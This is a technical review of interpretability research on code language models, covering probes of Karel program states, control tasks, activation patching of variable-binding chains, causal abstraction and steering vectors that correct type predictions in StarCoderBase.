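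The probe scores rose as the model's programs improved. Over the second half of training, the share of correct programs went from about 10 percent to over 90. A linear fit to the probe scores explained most of the variation in that share, with an R² of 0.90 for the linear probe, 0.89 with one hidden layer and 0.82 with two. We'd expect this if the model needed the states to write correct programs. But the fit covers only about ten snapshots, and almost anything that improves steadily over the same period would correlate strongly too. Early in training, the scores meant little. At one point the model responded to every prompt with nine `pickMarker` commands, so the robot never moved and its states were very easy to predict.

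Jin and Rinard also probed for states further ahead. As a baseline, they took the true current state and assumed that it wouldn't change.

| Method | Current state | One command later | Two commands later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2% | 61.1% | 60.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% |
| Repeat the true current state | 100% | 83.9% | 75.6% |

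Only one of the six probe results for future states beats the baseline, and only by 1.7 points. But the baseline starts from the true current state, which the probes have to recover first. A probe that recovered the current state 82.3 percent of the time and repeated it as its prediction would score about 69 percent one command later (0.823 × 0.839), plus some correct guesses by luck, assuming its errors were unrelated to whether the state changes. The probe with two hidden layers scored 79.2 percent, so the activations probably contain some information about commands the model hasn't written yet. Some of this information may just be about the goal, since the output grids are in the prompt and later states tend to be closer to them.

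The model might also be recalling states from its training text. Jin and Rinard checked this by looking at states after five or fewer commands, because every training program had at least six. The larger probe still read the direction correctly 87.1 percent of the time after five commands. Its accuracy for position fell from 93.3 percent after one command to 62.9 percent after eight, as it would if errors built up along the path. The check can't fully rule out recall, because a longer program can end in the same state as a shorter one, for instance by adding a left turn and a right turn. The linear probe's accuracy for direction also jumped from 51.5 to 59.9 percent between five and six commands, and Jin and Rinard accept that some recall occurs.

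### Whether the probe does the work

The activations might contain only the input grids and a list of the commands so far. Because the probe is trained on the correct states, it could itself learn to run the program from that list. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. In the MIT News article *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Jin compares the probe to a forensic analyst who finds the raw instructions in a pile of data and follows them to work out where the robot went.

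This worry predates the research on code. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that if a representation preserves its whole input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from it. They proposed measuring this with a control task. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave each word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always have tag 17. No grammatical rule predicts these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

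A linear probe on activations from ELMo, a language model older than BERT, got 97.2 percent of real tags and 71.2 percent of random ones right. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking that hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the random-tag score to 80.6 percent and the real-tag score by 0.1 points. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0.

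To memorise a random tag for each word, a probe has to recognise the word, so its control score depends partly on how clearly the activations identify words. This complicates the reading in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem. Its method of probing a model through prompts scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

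*Before the Choice* (2026), citing work by Pimentel and colleagues, notes that simple probes aren't automatically the right choice either. It adds that in a deterministic model the input fixes every activation, so activations can't contain information that the input lacks. A probe can only help to show how the model has organised the input's information.

Researchers now often design a control to test for the specific shortcut they suspect, though *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) simply retrained its probes of program properties on shuffled labels. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the property of interest was more common early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes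 still outperformed their controls.

### Earlier probes for syntax trees

The same doubt applies to the older probes of code models, which looked mainly for syntax. According to *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022), Karmakar and Robbes predicted simple properties such as a program's length, and Troshin and Chirkova added the depth of tokens in the syntax tree. Wan and colleagues then recovered a simplified tree without labels, while AST-Probe recovers the whole tree.

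The method first turns the syntax tree into lists that a probe can predict. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, one list records the height of the smallest subtree that contains both. In `c += 1` followed by `break`, the height is 2 for `c` and `+=`, 1 for `+=` and `1`, and 3 for `1` and `break`. The relative sizes of these heights are enough to rebuild the tree's shape. Splitting the tokens at the largest height separates `break` from the rest, and splitting at the next largest separates `c` from `+= 1`. Two more lists supply the labels. The probe learns to project the model's activations onto a smaller subspace and predicts the lists from there. It recovered trees from five models, and the middle layers contained most of the information.

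*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (2022) extended this probing to control flow and dependencies between parts of a program. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) tested whether pairs of tokens form separate clusters by their distance in the syntax tree.

*DeepCodeProbe* (2024) explains the reasoning behind AST-Probe. Since the lists determine the tree, a probe that predicts them from activations indicates that the model represents syntax. But the source text also determines the tree, so the probe may be doing some of the parsing itself. One of the five models was RoBERTa, a general language model, so a recovered tree doesn't necessarily reflect anything a model learned specifically from code.

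### New meanings for the same commands

For Karel, a control task like Hewitt and Liang's would assign random features to each program state. Jin and Rinard rejected this because even a perfect list of the commands wouldn't help a probe predict random features, so the probe's failure wouldn't be evidence against the syntactic record hypothesis. They instead changed what the commands mean, which gave them labels that a probe could compute from such a list as easily as the true states.

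They kept the programs and the activations, and reran every program from the same starting grids with the new meanings. Then they trained new probes to predict the new states from the old activations. If the activations contain only a record of the text, a new probe should do as well as the original, because it can learn one set of meanings as easily as another. If they contain the robot's actual states, the new probe should do worse, because it has to convert them into the new states.

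In the "flip" version, the two turn commands trade meanings. In the "adversarial" version, `move` turns the robot left, `turnRight` moves it forward, `turnLeft` turns it right, and the two marker commands become turns. The program from before then runs as follows:

| Command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move` | (0, 1), north | (0, 1), north | (0, 0), west |
| `turnRight` | (0, 1), east | (0, 1), west | (−1, 0), west |
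| `move` | (1, 1), east | (−1, 1), west | (−1, 0), south |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 1), north | (−1, 1), north | (−1, 0), west |
| `move` | (1, 1), north | (−1, 2), north | (−1, 0), south |

The flipped path mirrors the original until the last command, when the obstacle blocks only the original path. For the current state, the probes scored:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
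| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All the new probes did worse than the original ones, and five of the six gaps widened significantly as the model's programs improved. Jin and Rinard therefore reject the syntactic record hypothesis.

Still, the new probes did well. The largest one predicted adversarial states with a score of 76.1 percent, and for states two commands back it scored 83.1 percent, close to the original probe's 85.4. The original state alone doesn't determine the adversarial one, so the activations probably contain much of the record of commands. The experiment is evidence against the claim that they contain only that record.

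### A fairer comparison

The gaps have two other possible causes. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) found both in the 2023 version of their experiment, and the later version has them too. First, the output grids in the prompt come from the original meanings. In the example, they show the robot at (1, 1), facing north, which helps a probe for the original states more than a probe for the adversarial ones. Second, the adversarial meanings may be harder to learn. `putMarker` and `pickMarker` normally affect neither position nor direction, but in the adversarial version they turn the robot, so a probe has more commands to track.

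Flipping left and right makes the task no harder, but the result of the flip seems to depend on the output grids. In one test, Jin and Rinard replaced those grids with empty ones and had the model process the original random programs. For the state just before the next command, the largest probe scored 82.5 percent with the original meanings and 82.4 percent with the flipped ones. It scored 77.7 percent with the adversarial meanings, but that could still be because they make the task harder.

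*Latent Causal Probing* treats the issue as a question about training. Let acc(M, M′) be a probe's accuracy when the model learned from programs with meanings M and the probe learns and predicts states under meanings M′. The model's own contribution is the accuracy that would disappear if it had trained on M′ instead:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M', M)$$

Computing this directly would require training a second model. But if acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M), then

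$$\text{contribution} \ge \text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M, M')$$

and the right-hand side needs only a second probe. The condition holds when the two sets of meanings are equally hard, so Jin and Rinard permuted only `move` and the two turns. They also used random programs and replaced the output grid with a copy of the input.

For states after six to ten commands, which the model had seen as outputs in training, the remaining gap was about 12 points with one hidden layer and 15 with two. For shorter and longer programs, it was about 4 points with one layer and 7 with two. The probes' raw accuracy was higher on these other lengths (about 52 percent against 48 with one layer, and 58 against 51 with two), even though the model contributed less.

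Swapping only the two turns gave a gap of about zero. Jin and Rinard explain that the new states are usually mirror images of the original ones, so a probe can easily compute them from the original states. That makes the flip a weak test whichever hypothesis is true, and the small flip gaps in the earlier experiment may have come largely from the output grids. Permuting all three commands gives better evidence that this model represents the robot's states. *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (Jin, 2024) combines both methods and concludes more broadly that language models can learn the hidden variables behind their training text. The experiments support this for one small model and a language without loops.

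The method also requires an alternative set of rules that would have produced different text. Jin and Rinard note that such an alternative is hard to imagine for parts of speech, since it's unclear what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. For syntax trees in code, a rough equivalent might be to swap the precedence of `+` and `*` and train a new probe on the resulting trees.

### Whether the model uses the states

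These tests change what a probe has to predict, but leave the model's activations and output unchanged. They can therefore support the claim that the model represents the robot's states, but not that it uses them. Rinard told MIT News that the results are consistent with the model using the states to solve the task, but that the experiments "are not designed to answer" whether it does. The robot's direction could be like b in the two-number model, which is easy to read but doesn't affect the output.

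Using the states would help the model choose commands, since a robot one step short of its goal needs a `move`. To test whether the model uses them, an experimenter could change the direction in the activations from east to north when the model reaches the third command in the example. If the model relies on that direction, it should no longer write `turnLeft`. Jin and Rinard mention a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a transformer on games of Othello and edited the board position in its activations. The transformer then produced moves that fitted the edited board.

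Such tests don't always confirm what a probe suggests. *Before the Choice* cites Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes can accurately read properties a model doesn't need for its task. Elazar and colleagues removed the information a probe had found and measured how the model's output changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a probe's accuracy needn't correlate with how important the property is to the task. The same paper cites later work that requires the removal to be complete and to leave unrelated information intact.

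Probe accuracy can overstate or understate how much a model uses a concept. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. Probes could read the count from the objects' activations in the final layer, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

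A probe may also find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a probe accuracy of 73.9 percent on such errors in one setting and interprets this as information that is present but not used. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, use a small example to show that the model may still be using the information. Suppose the right answer Z is 0 or 1, equally often, and the activations contain it. The model always gives answer 0 a logit of 0 and answer 1 a logit of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1, so it always outputs 0. A probe finds the right answer on every error, but the logit for answer 1 also reveals it. The model's computation therefore depends on Z, but not strongly enough to change the output.

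## Following chains of variable assignments in a small transformer

Jin and Rinard read the Karel robot's state from activations but never changed those activations to see how the program would be affected. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) made such changes in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, which uses an even simpler language, and followed a single digit through a network from the line that assigned it to the model's answer.

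Each of their programs has 16 assignments and a final line that asks for the value of one variable. An assignment gives a variable, named by a single letter, either a digit or the value of an earlier variable. A shortened program might read:

```
a = 5
b = a
c = b
#c:
```

To find the answer, one can go from `c` to `b`, from `b` to `a`, and from `a` to 5. That makes three steps, or hops, and the training programs need between one and four. But a model could also get this program right by repeating the digit on line 1. That shortcut fails once an unrelated chain comes first:

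```
d = 3
e = d
a = 5
b = a
c = b
#c:
```

The shortcut now gives 3, while the right answer is still 5. Wu and colleagues filled their programs with such distractor chains, some of which branch off from the correct one. They also favoured long chains by setting the probability of extending a chain proportional to the cube of its length. In earlier trials with simpler programs, models could succeed by picking the value of the longest chain, so the researchers made sure most programs had several long ones. As a side effect, the answer was often on the first line, because long chains tend to start early.

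### Three phases of training

The model is a transformer with 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, which separately select what to read from earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues trained the model from scratch on 450,000 programs.

| Training steps | Test accuracy | What the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | The answer is a digit |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | up to 56% | Repeat the digit on line 1, or sometimes line 2 |
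| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | Follow the chain |

In the middle phase, accuracy was above 90 percent when the answer was on line 1 and about 65 percent when it was on line 2. The model also did better on longer chains, as would be expected if it relied on early lines rather than following the chains. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same phases.

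The final model's accuracy of 99.9 percent shows that it can handle programs on which the shortcut fails, but not how it answers the programs on which the shortcut works.

### Swapping one activation

Activation patching can settle this. The experimenter changes `a = 5` to `a = 8` in the first program, runs the model and records its activations. The experimenter then runs the original program again, but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the changed run and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer changes from 5 to 8, the replaced activation carried the digit. Because the two programs differ only in that digit, it causes every difference between their activations. The steering vector in the two-number model lacked this control and carried two properties at once.

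Where the swap should work depends on the hypothesis. If the model follows the chain, it might copy the digit from line 1 to the `a` in `b = a`, then to the `b` in `c = b`, and finally to the colon at the end, where it produces its answer. If it uses the shortcut, the digit goes directly from line 1 to the colon. Both hypotheses predict an answer of 5 without a swap, but they disagree as soon as an experimenter intervenes:

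| Activation taken from the run with `a = 8` | Answer if the model follows the chain | Answer if it uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| `a` in `b = a`, middle layers | 8 | 5 |
| Final colon, just after the first layer | 5 | 8 |

A swap at `a` has no effect before the digit arrives there or after later tokens have finished reading it.

Researchers also call this an interchange intervention, because it gives the activation the value it would have had on another input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the two names describe the same operation for neural networks.

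### Where the digit goes

Wu and colleagues found that in programs with the answer after line 2, the digit mostly travels along the chain. Swaps worked at the right-hand sides of the assignments in layers 6 to 9, and at the queried variable around layer 10. They then swapped the outputs of single heads. The first hop depended mainly on head 5 of layer 6, and to a lesser extent on head 7 of layer 7. Head 2 of layer 7, head 3 of layer 8 and head 4 of layer 9 carried the second and third hops, and three heads in layer 11 moved the digit to the output position. The layer 8 head took part in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the model represents a value similarly at each step.

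When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two or more hops, the model moves the digit to the colon almost immediately. Swaps at the colon in layer 2 changed the answer more than 80 percent of the time, and this continued to the end of training. So if a full-length program began with `a = 5`, `b = a` and `c = b`, the trained model would probably answer by the shortcut, even though it has a mechanism for following chains. In that case, it would be plausible but false to explain a correct answer by saying that the model went from `c` to `b` to `a`.

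Wu and colleagues conclude that the model builds its general mechanism on top of the earlier shortcuts instead of replacing them. Their results support this for line 1, but the line 2 shortcut was active only early in training. The swaps also don't show what makes the chain mechanism override the shortcut when the two give different answers.

Tests on unfamiliar programs are consistent with this explanation. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17, as one would expect of a shortcut tied to the training format. Accuracy remained high when the answer was further down, on programs of 2 to 25 lines and on chains of up to 13 hops.

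It is unclear how the model follows 13 hops. In the swap experiments, the digit moves down the chain roughly one line per layer, starting in layer 6, so a 12-layer network has too few layers left to pass it down 13 lines this way. Even in four-hop programs, swaps stopped working after the second line of the chain. The digit may reach later lines by several routes, so that changing one activation isn't enough, much as a and c were redundant in the extended toy model. Whatever the reason, the heads Wu and colleagues identified can only be part of the mechanism.

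### Names and values inside an activation

Swapping a whole activation shows that the digit passes through it, but not which part of the vector holds the digit. To find out, Wu and colleagues projected each 512-number activation onto the 256 directions along which the activations varied most. They then used one linear classifier to select 10 of these directions for predicting the digit on a line, and another to select 26 for predicting the name of the variable being assigned. Swapping only the 10 directions for digits produced the intended answer 92.17 percent of the time, compared with 87.08 percent for the 26 directions for names.

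Wu and colleagues used a probe to find a candidate location and an intervention to test it. They don't report what happens when they swap the same number of other directions, which would show how specific the effect is. Swapping part of a vector can also produce a combination that no real program would, as in Grant and colleagues' disc example.

Wu and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the current value of every variable from the activation at the end of each line. The best layer gave the right value for only 30.87 percent of assigned variables, and the complete state for 8.90 percent of lines. They take this as a sign that the model tracks only what is needed for the answer. But the query comes last, so while processing an assignment the model has no information about which variable will be queried. It seems more likely that each line holds its own variable's value and that no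 single token holds them all. A probe of one token would then fail even though the information is available across the program.

### Causal abstraction

The comparison between predicted and actual answers has a general form. Write the hypothesis as a small algorithm with a variable for each step: A is the digit, B = A, C = B, and the output is C. Then match each variable to a part of the network, for instance B to the activation at `a` in `b = a` in a middle layer. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on matching parts always have matching effects. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues,

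$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\omega$ gives the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's values. If $i$ replaces the activation for B with one from the run with `a = 8`, then $\omega(i)$ sets B to 8. The algorithm outputs 8, so the network should too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the two outputs agree.

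A trained network rarely stores a variable in its own separate set of activations, so researchers often transform the activations before swapping parts of them. A common technique, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activation space that makes the network's answers after a swap agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. A rotation is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, so one could allow any reversible function.

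### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The proof requires a few fairly mild conditions: different inputs produce different activations in every layer, each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output, and the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

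A network that only repeats the digit on line 1 shows why this works. Suppose the test contains only programs for which that digit is the right answer. Every program produces different activations, so a complicated enough map can identify the program from them, compute B and put it in a slot. When an experimenter changes the slot to 8, running the map in reverse produces the activations of a program that begins with `a = 8`. The rest of the network then repeats the 8, as the chain algorithm predicts. Every swap succeeds, even though only the map has followed the chain. The Karel probes raised a similar worry, that a probe might run the program itself.

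Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences that introduce two people and then have one give something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With flexible maps, they matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to Pythia models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also learn some of the task.

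Linear maps can miss concepts that a network stores in other ways, but maps without this restriction can find almost anything. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even some linear maps connect causally unrelated features into a pathway that imitates the hypothesised variable. In its example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

The variable-binding results are less open than most to the concern that the interventions were fitted to change the model's answer. The main experiments swapped whole activations at chosen tokens, without any learned map. The partial swaps used directions that a classifier had selected for predicting digits or names, not directions found by searching for whatever would change the answer.

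Geiger, who also worked on the variable-binding study, and colleagues accept the theorem. They are even willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives an experimenter control over the network. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what the network does on inputs that weren't used to find the map. Sutter and colleagues' finding that their flexible maps failed on test sentences with names absent from training supports this reply. The maps still worked on new sentences with familiar names, so a held-out test set isn't enough. The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that would make a lookup table fail.

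The chain hypothesis does well by this standard, since a model trained on chains of at most four hops handled 13-hop chains. It's less clear that the specific heads explain that success.

### Variable binding in pretrained models

A more basic objection is that this model was trained only on assignment chains, so it had to learn to follow them. A model trained on ordinary code and text may not have to.

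The closest test in ordinary pretrained models suggests that most can barely follow such chains. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) gave similar chains to 13 general-purpose models and asked for the answer immediately. The models reliably followed only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. Given three chains, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, chose the right value 83.5 percent of the time when each chain had three lines and 41.5 percent when each had five. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

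Qwen3-8B also seems to work in the opposite direction from the small model, which moves the value forward along the chain. Jin and colleagues changed one root value or one reference at a time and patched activations to trace the effect. The root value stayed on its own line until about layer 32, while information about the references reached the query earlier, starting with the nearest. In the first example, this means the query traces the references back from `c` to `a` and gets the 5 only at the end.

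Jin and colleagues then added a small trained adjustment of 65,537 parameters at layer 14, leaving the rest of Qwen3-8B unchanged. Accuracy on chains of 24 lines rose from 15.5 to 99 percent. The model now passed information about which chain each line belonged to forward through the program. When they blocked attention in layers 14 to 22 from each line to the line that defined its variable, accuracy on chains of six to twelve lines fell to about chance. Blocking the same attention in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98 percent or more. Qwen3-8B thus has layers that can follow long chains, but it doesn't use them this way by default.

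Results from other pretrained models also give reason to doubt that there is one universal circuit. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested models on matching people to the cities they live in. Removing a selected group of attention heads lowered Pythia 1B's accuracy from 49.0 to 32.8 percent, but heads chosen the same way in another model of similar size had no causal effect.

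The best evidence from models trained on real code comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). They trained transformers on Python while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves far fewer connections to trace. In one task, a variable called `current` starts as either a set or a string, and the model has to choose between `.add` and `+=` when the name appears again. The model does this in two hops. First, one attention head copies the name `current` to the `set()` token. Then a later head uses the name to find that token and copies its value to the end of the program, where the model uses it to choose between the two.

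Across a collection of such tasks, Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the relevant circuit at its average activation, and the model still performed the task. When they removed only the circuit, performance dropped severely. Together, these tests check whether the circuit is both sufficient and necessary, which most interventions on code models don't do. However, the models are small and unusual by design, and their training is too inefficient for large systems. The circuit shows that a model can learn from ordinary Python to look up variables by name, but a standard code model may do it differently.

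## Correcting type predictions by changing activations

Gao and colleagues traced a circuit that a small model used to look up whether a variable held a set or a string. Programmers often write a variable's type into the code, as in `config: dict`, and a code model can predict the type where this annotation is missing. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied this task in StarCoderBase, a family of ordinary open code models. They made correct predictions fail by editing details of the program that don't affect the type, then corrected many of these errors by adding a vector to the model's activations. They conclude that the models have a general mechanism for predicting types, but that an unusual-looking program can fail to activate it.

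Earlier tests, such as the renaming experiments by Hooda and colleagues, used only inputs and outputs, so they couldn't explain such failures. The output would be wrong whether the model had learned only to guess from names or had learned to work out what the code does but failed to apply this to the edited program.

### Making a model mispredict a type

Python and TypeScript are gradually typed, so type annotations are optional. In the prediction task, one annotation is missing and the model must supply a type that passes the type checker. No algorithm can solve this for every program, and companies such as Airbnb and Dropbox have spent years adding annotations by hand.

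Often, the best evidence for a type comes after the annotation:

```
def is_palindrome(s: ____):
    s = s.lower()
    return s[::-1] == s
```

The call to `lower` suggests that `s` is a string, but a model that reads from left to right would have to choose a type before reaching that call. StarCoderBase avoids this problem because it was also trained to fill gaps in code. The prompt contains the code before the gap, then the code after it, and finally a marker for the start of the missing part. By the time the model reaches the marker, it has read all the code around the gap, and the next token it predicts begins the type.

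Lucchetti and Guha took annotated files from GitHub and kept the annotations that the model predicted correctly. They then edited each program step by step, renaming variables, renaming types or deleting other annotations, until the prediction changed. In one 70-line Python program, the 1-billion-parameter model correctly predicted `dict` for an argument named `config`. After they renamed the argument to `__tmp0` throughout, without changing how the code used it, the model predicted `Repository`, a type it had made up.

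### Adding the average difference

Each pair of prompts consists of an original $x^+$, for which the model predicts the right type, and an edited version $x^-$, for which it doesn't. Let $A_\ell(x)$ be the activation at the final marker in layer $\ell$, and let $D$ be the set of pairs. The steering vector for that layer is

$$t_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x^+,\,x^-) \in D} \left(A_\ell(x^+) - A_\ell(x^-)\right)$$

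When the model processed a new edited program, the researchers added $t_\ell$ to the model's activation at the marker. They computed the vectors from up to 2,000 pairs per type of edit, with no target type appearing more than 25 times, and tested them on programs from other files. In the smaller model, they steered layers 10 to 14 together.

The table gives the share of wrong predictions that steering corrected in this model. Without steering, every score would be zero, because the test included only prompts that the model got wrong. "Own" means the steering vector was computed from the same programming language as the test prompts, and "other" means it was computed from the other language.

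| Edits | Python: own | Python: other | Python: random | TypeScript: own | TypeScript: other | TypeScript: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90% | 85% | 10% | 75% | 77% | 11% |
| Rename variables | 24% | 24% | 17% | 29% | 20% | 26% |
| Remove annotations | 48% | 38% | 20% | 41% | 36% | 31% |
| Rename types and variables | 56% | 38% | 13% | 49% | 55% | 9% |
| Rename types, remove annotations | 60% | 60% | 11% | 63% | 64% | 11% |
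| Rename variables, remove annotations | 39% | 26% | 18% | 30% | 36% | 22% |
| All edits | 36% | 27% | 16% | 51% | 34% | 11% |

The 7-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern in Python. Steering corrected 84 percent of its errors after type renaming (7 percent with a random vector), 20 percent after variable renaming (11 percent) and 50 percent after all edits (10 percent).

Lucchetti and Guha also fine-tuned the smaller model on Python programs with renamed types. After one pass through the data, the fine-tuned model was about as accurate on the test programs as the steered model. They regard fine-tuning as an upper limit on what the model can achieve at a narrow task, and take the similar accuracy as a sign that steering reaches the part of the model responsible for types. But similar accuracy doesn't show that the two methods change the same thing, and they made this comparison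 only for renamed types, where steering works best.

### The argument for a shared mechanism

The best argument for their conclusion is that one vector corrects many different types. Adding it leads to `dict` in one program and `str` in another, so the vector can't contain the answer. The information that distinguishes the two cases must come from the programs, so it survived the edits and the model can still use it to predict the correct type. Accuracy also didn't depend much on how common a type was, so the vector wasn't simply making common types more likely.

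The transfer between languages suggests that the vector doesn't depend on Python's or TypeScript's syntax. For renamed types, a vector from one language worked about as well in the other as that language's own vector. Lucchetti and Guha say that transferred vectors are nearly as effective in general, but this overstates the results for some of the other edits. With all edits combined, for instance, the Python vector corrected 34 percent of TypeScript errors, compared with 51 percent for the TypeScript vector.

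Lucchetti and Guha (2025) extended the study to five models in a later paper with the same title, adding Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, CodeLlama Instruct 7B and Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B. They used 100 test prompts for each model and type of edit. Steering the middle layers corrected 50 to 60 percent of TypeScript errors after all edits, and up to 80 percent after type renaming. Vectors again transferred between the languages.

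The later paper compares steering with prompting instead of fine-tuning. Putting two example problems in the prompt almost always helped less than steering, which Lucchetti and Guha take as evidence that the mechanism is hard to activate through the prompt. But two examples are few, and other prompts might do better.

### Why renamed variables matter most

Steering works worst when variables have been renamed, though it should still help there if the model can infer types from how the code uses a variable. In Python, the steering vector corrected about 186 of 773 errors, while a random vector corrected about 131. In TypeScript, the gap between the two was only three percentage points on 539 prompts, which could be due to chance. The Python vector did worse than a random one on these TypeScript prompts.

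The 90 percent success after type renaming is weaker evidence than it looks, because that edit leaves variable names alone. Lucchetti and Guha illustrate it with a program in which a class called `Point` becomes `Type0`:

```
def delta_x(p: Type0, x: ____):
    p.x = p.x + x
```

The correct type is `float`. A steered model could predict this from the addition or from the name `x`, which programmers often use for a coordinate. So the result doesn't show that the corrected prediction relies on anything better than names. The combined edits don't settle this either, because an error may come from a renamed type or a deleted annotation.

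The later paper offers an explanation that would reflect better on the models. Sometimes the "wrong" type passes the type checker, as when a model answers `any`, which permits every value, or `dict` where the programmer wrote the more specific `Config`. Across 70 combinations of model, language and edit, steering corrected fewer errors where more of the original mispredictions had passed the checker (r = −0.687). Lucchetti and Guha conclude that steering enables type prediction but doesn't make the types more precise. The correlation is across groups of programs, so it doesn't show that steering fails on the particular programs whose original answers passed the checker.

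Even if this explains the low score for renamed variables, it doesn't show that the models reason about types from the code. A model that relied on names might also predict a vague type when the name stopped being useful.

### What else the vector could be changing

The vector may only undo the effect of unusual names in the prompt. Names such as `Type0` and `__tmp0` are rare in real code, and the average difference in activations between original and edited programs would include the model's response to them. Subtracting that response could restore the original prediction, regardless of how the model made it. This would also explain the transfer between languages if the editing tool used the same kinds of placeholder in both.

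Lucchetti and Guha agree that the edits probably take the prompt outside the model's training distribution. They think the model then fails to recognise the task as type prediction, and that steering makes it recognise the task again. An experiment could test whether the vector has anything to do with the error. They edited each program until the prediction changed, so many programs must have had partly edited versions for which the model still predicted the right type. A vector computed from those versions would contain the effect of odd names without the effect of a wrong prediction. If it corrected just as many errors, there would be little reason to say that the original vector activates type prediction.

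Memorisation could also explain some of the corrections. The later paper notes that the original files were in most of the models' training data. A model may have predicted `dict` for `config` partly because it was trained on that file, and steering may help it recall the file despite the edits. Testing on other files doesn't rule this out, because the models may have trained on those too. Programs written after the models' training would be a better test.

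The errors may also be unusually easy to reverse. Since the editing stopped at the first wrong answer, the right type was probably a close second in many cases, and a small disturbance could restore it. That may be why random vectors corrected 9 to 31 percent of errors in the smaller model. Lucchetti and Guha compared steering with random vectors to test whether any noise would correct the errors, and for renamed types the difference is large enough to rule that out. But the test can't measure how many correct predictions the steering vector would spoil, because it included no prompts that the model had answered correctly.

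A more direct test would use programs in which an argument's name and the code suggest different types. For example, if an argument called `count` holds a string and the function calls `count.lower()`, a model that relies on the name should predict `int`, while one that relies on the code should predict `str`. If steering increased the share of `str` predictions in such programs, that would be much better evidence that the vector engages reasoning about types.

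### General limits of steering as evidence

Steering works much better for some concepts than for others, and a failure can come from the vector rather than the model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested mean-difference vectors on six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They compared each vector's effect with a signal-to-noise ratio:

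$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean difference between the two groups of activations, and the denominator adds up the variance within each group. The ratio is high when the groups are far apart and each group is tightly clustered. It correlated strongly with how well steering worked (r = 0.76), although Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that the relationship may not be causal.

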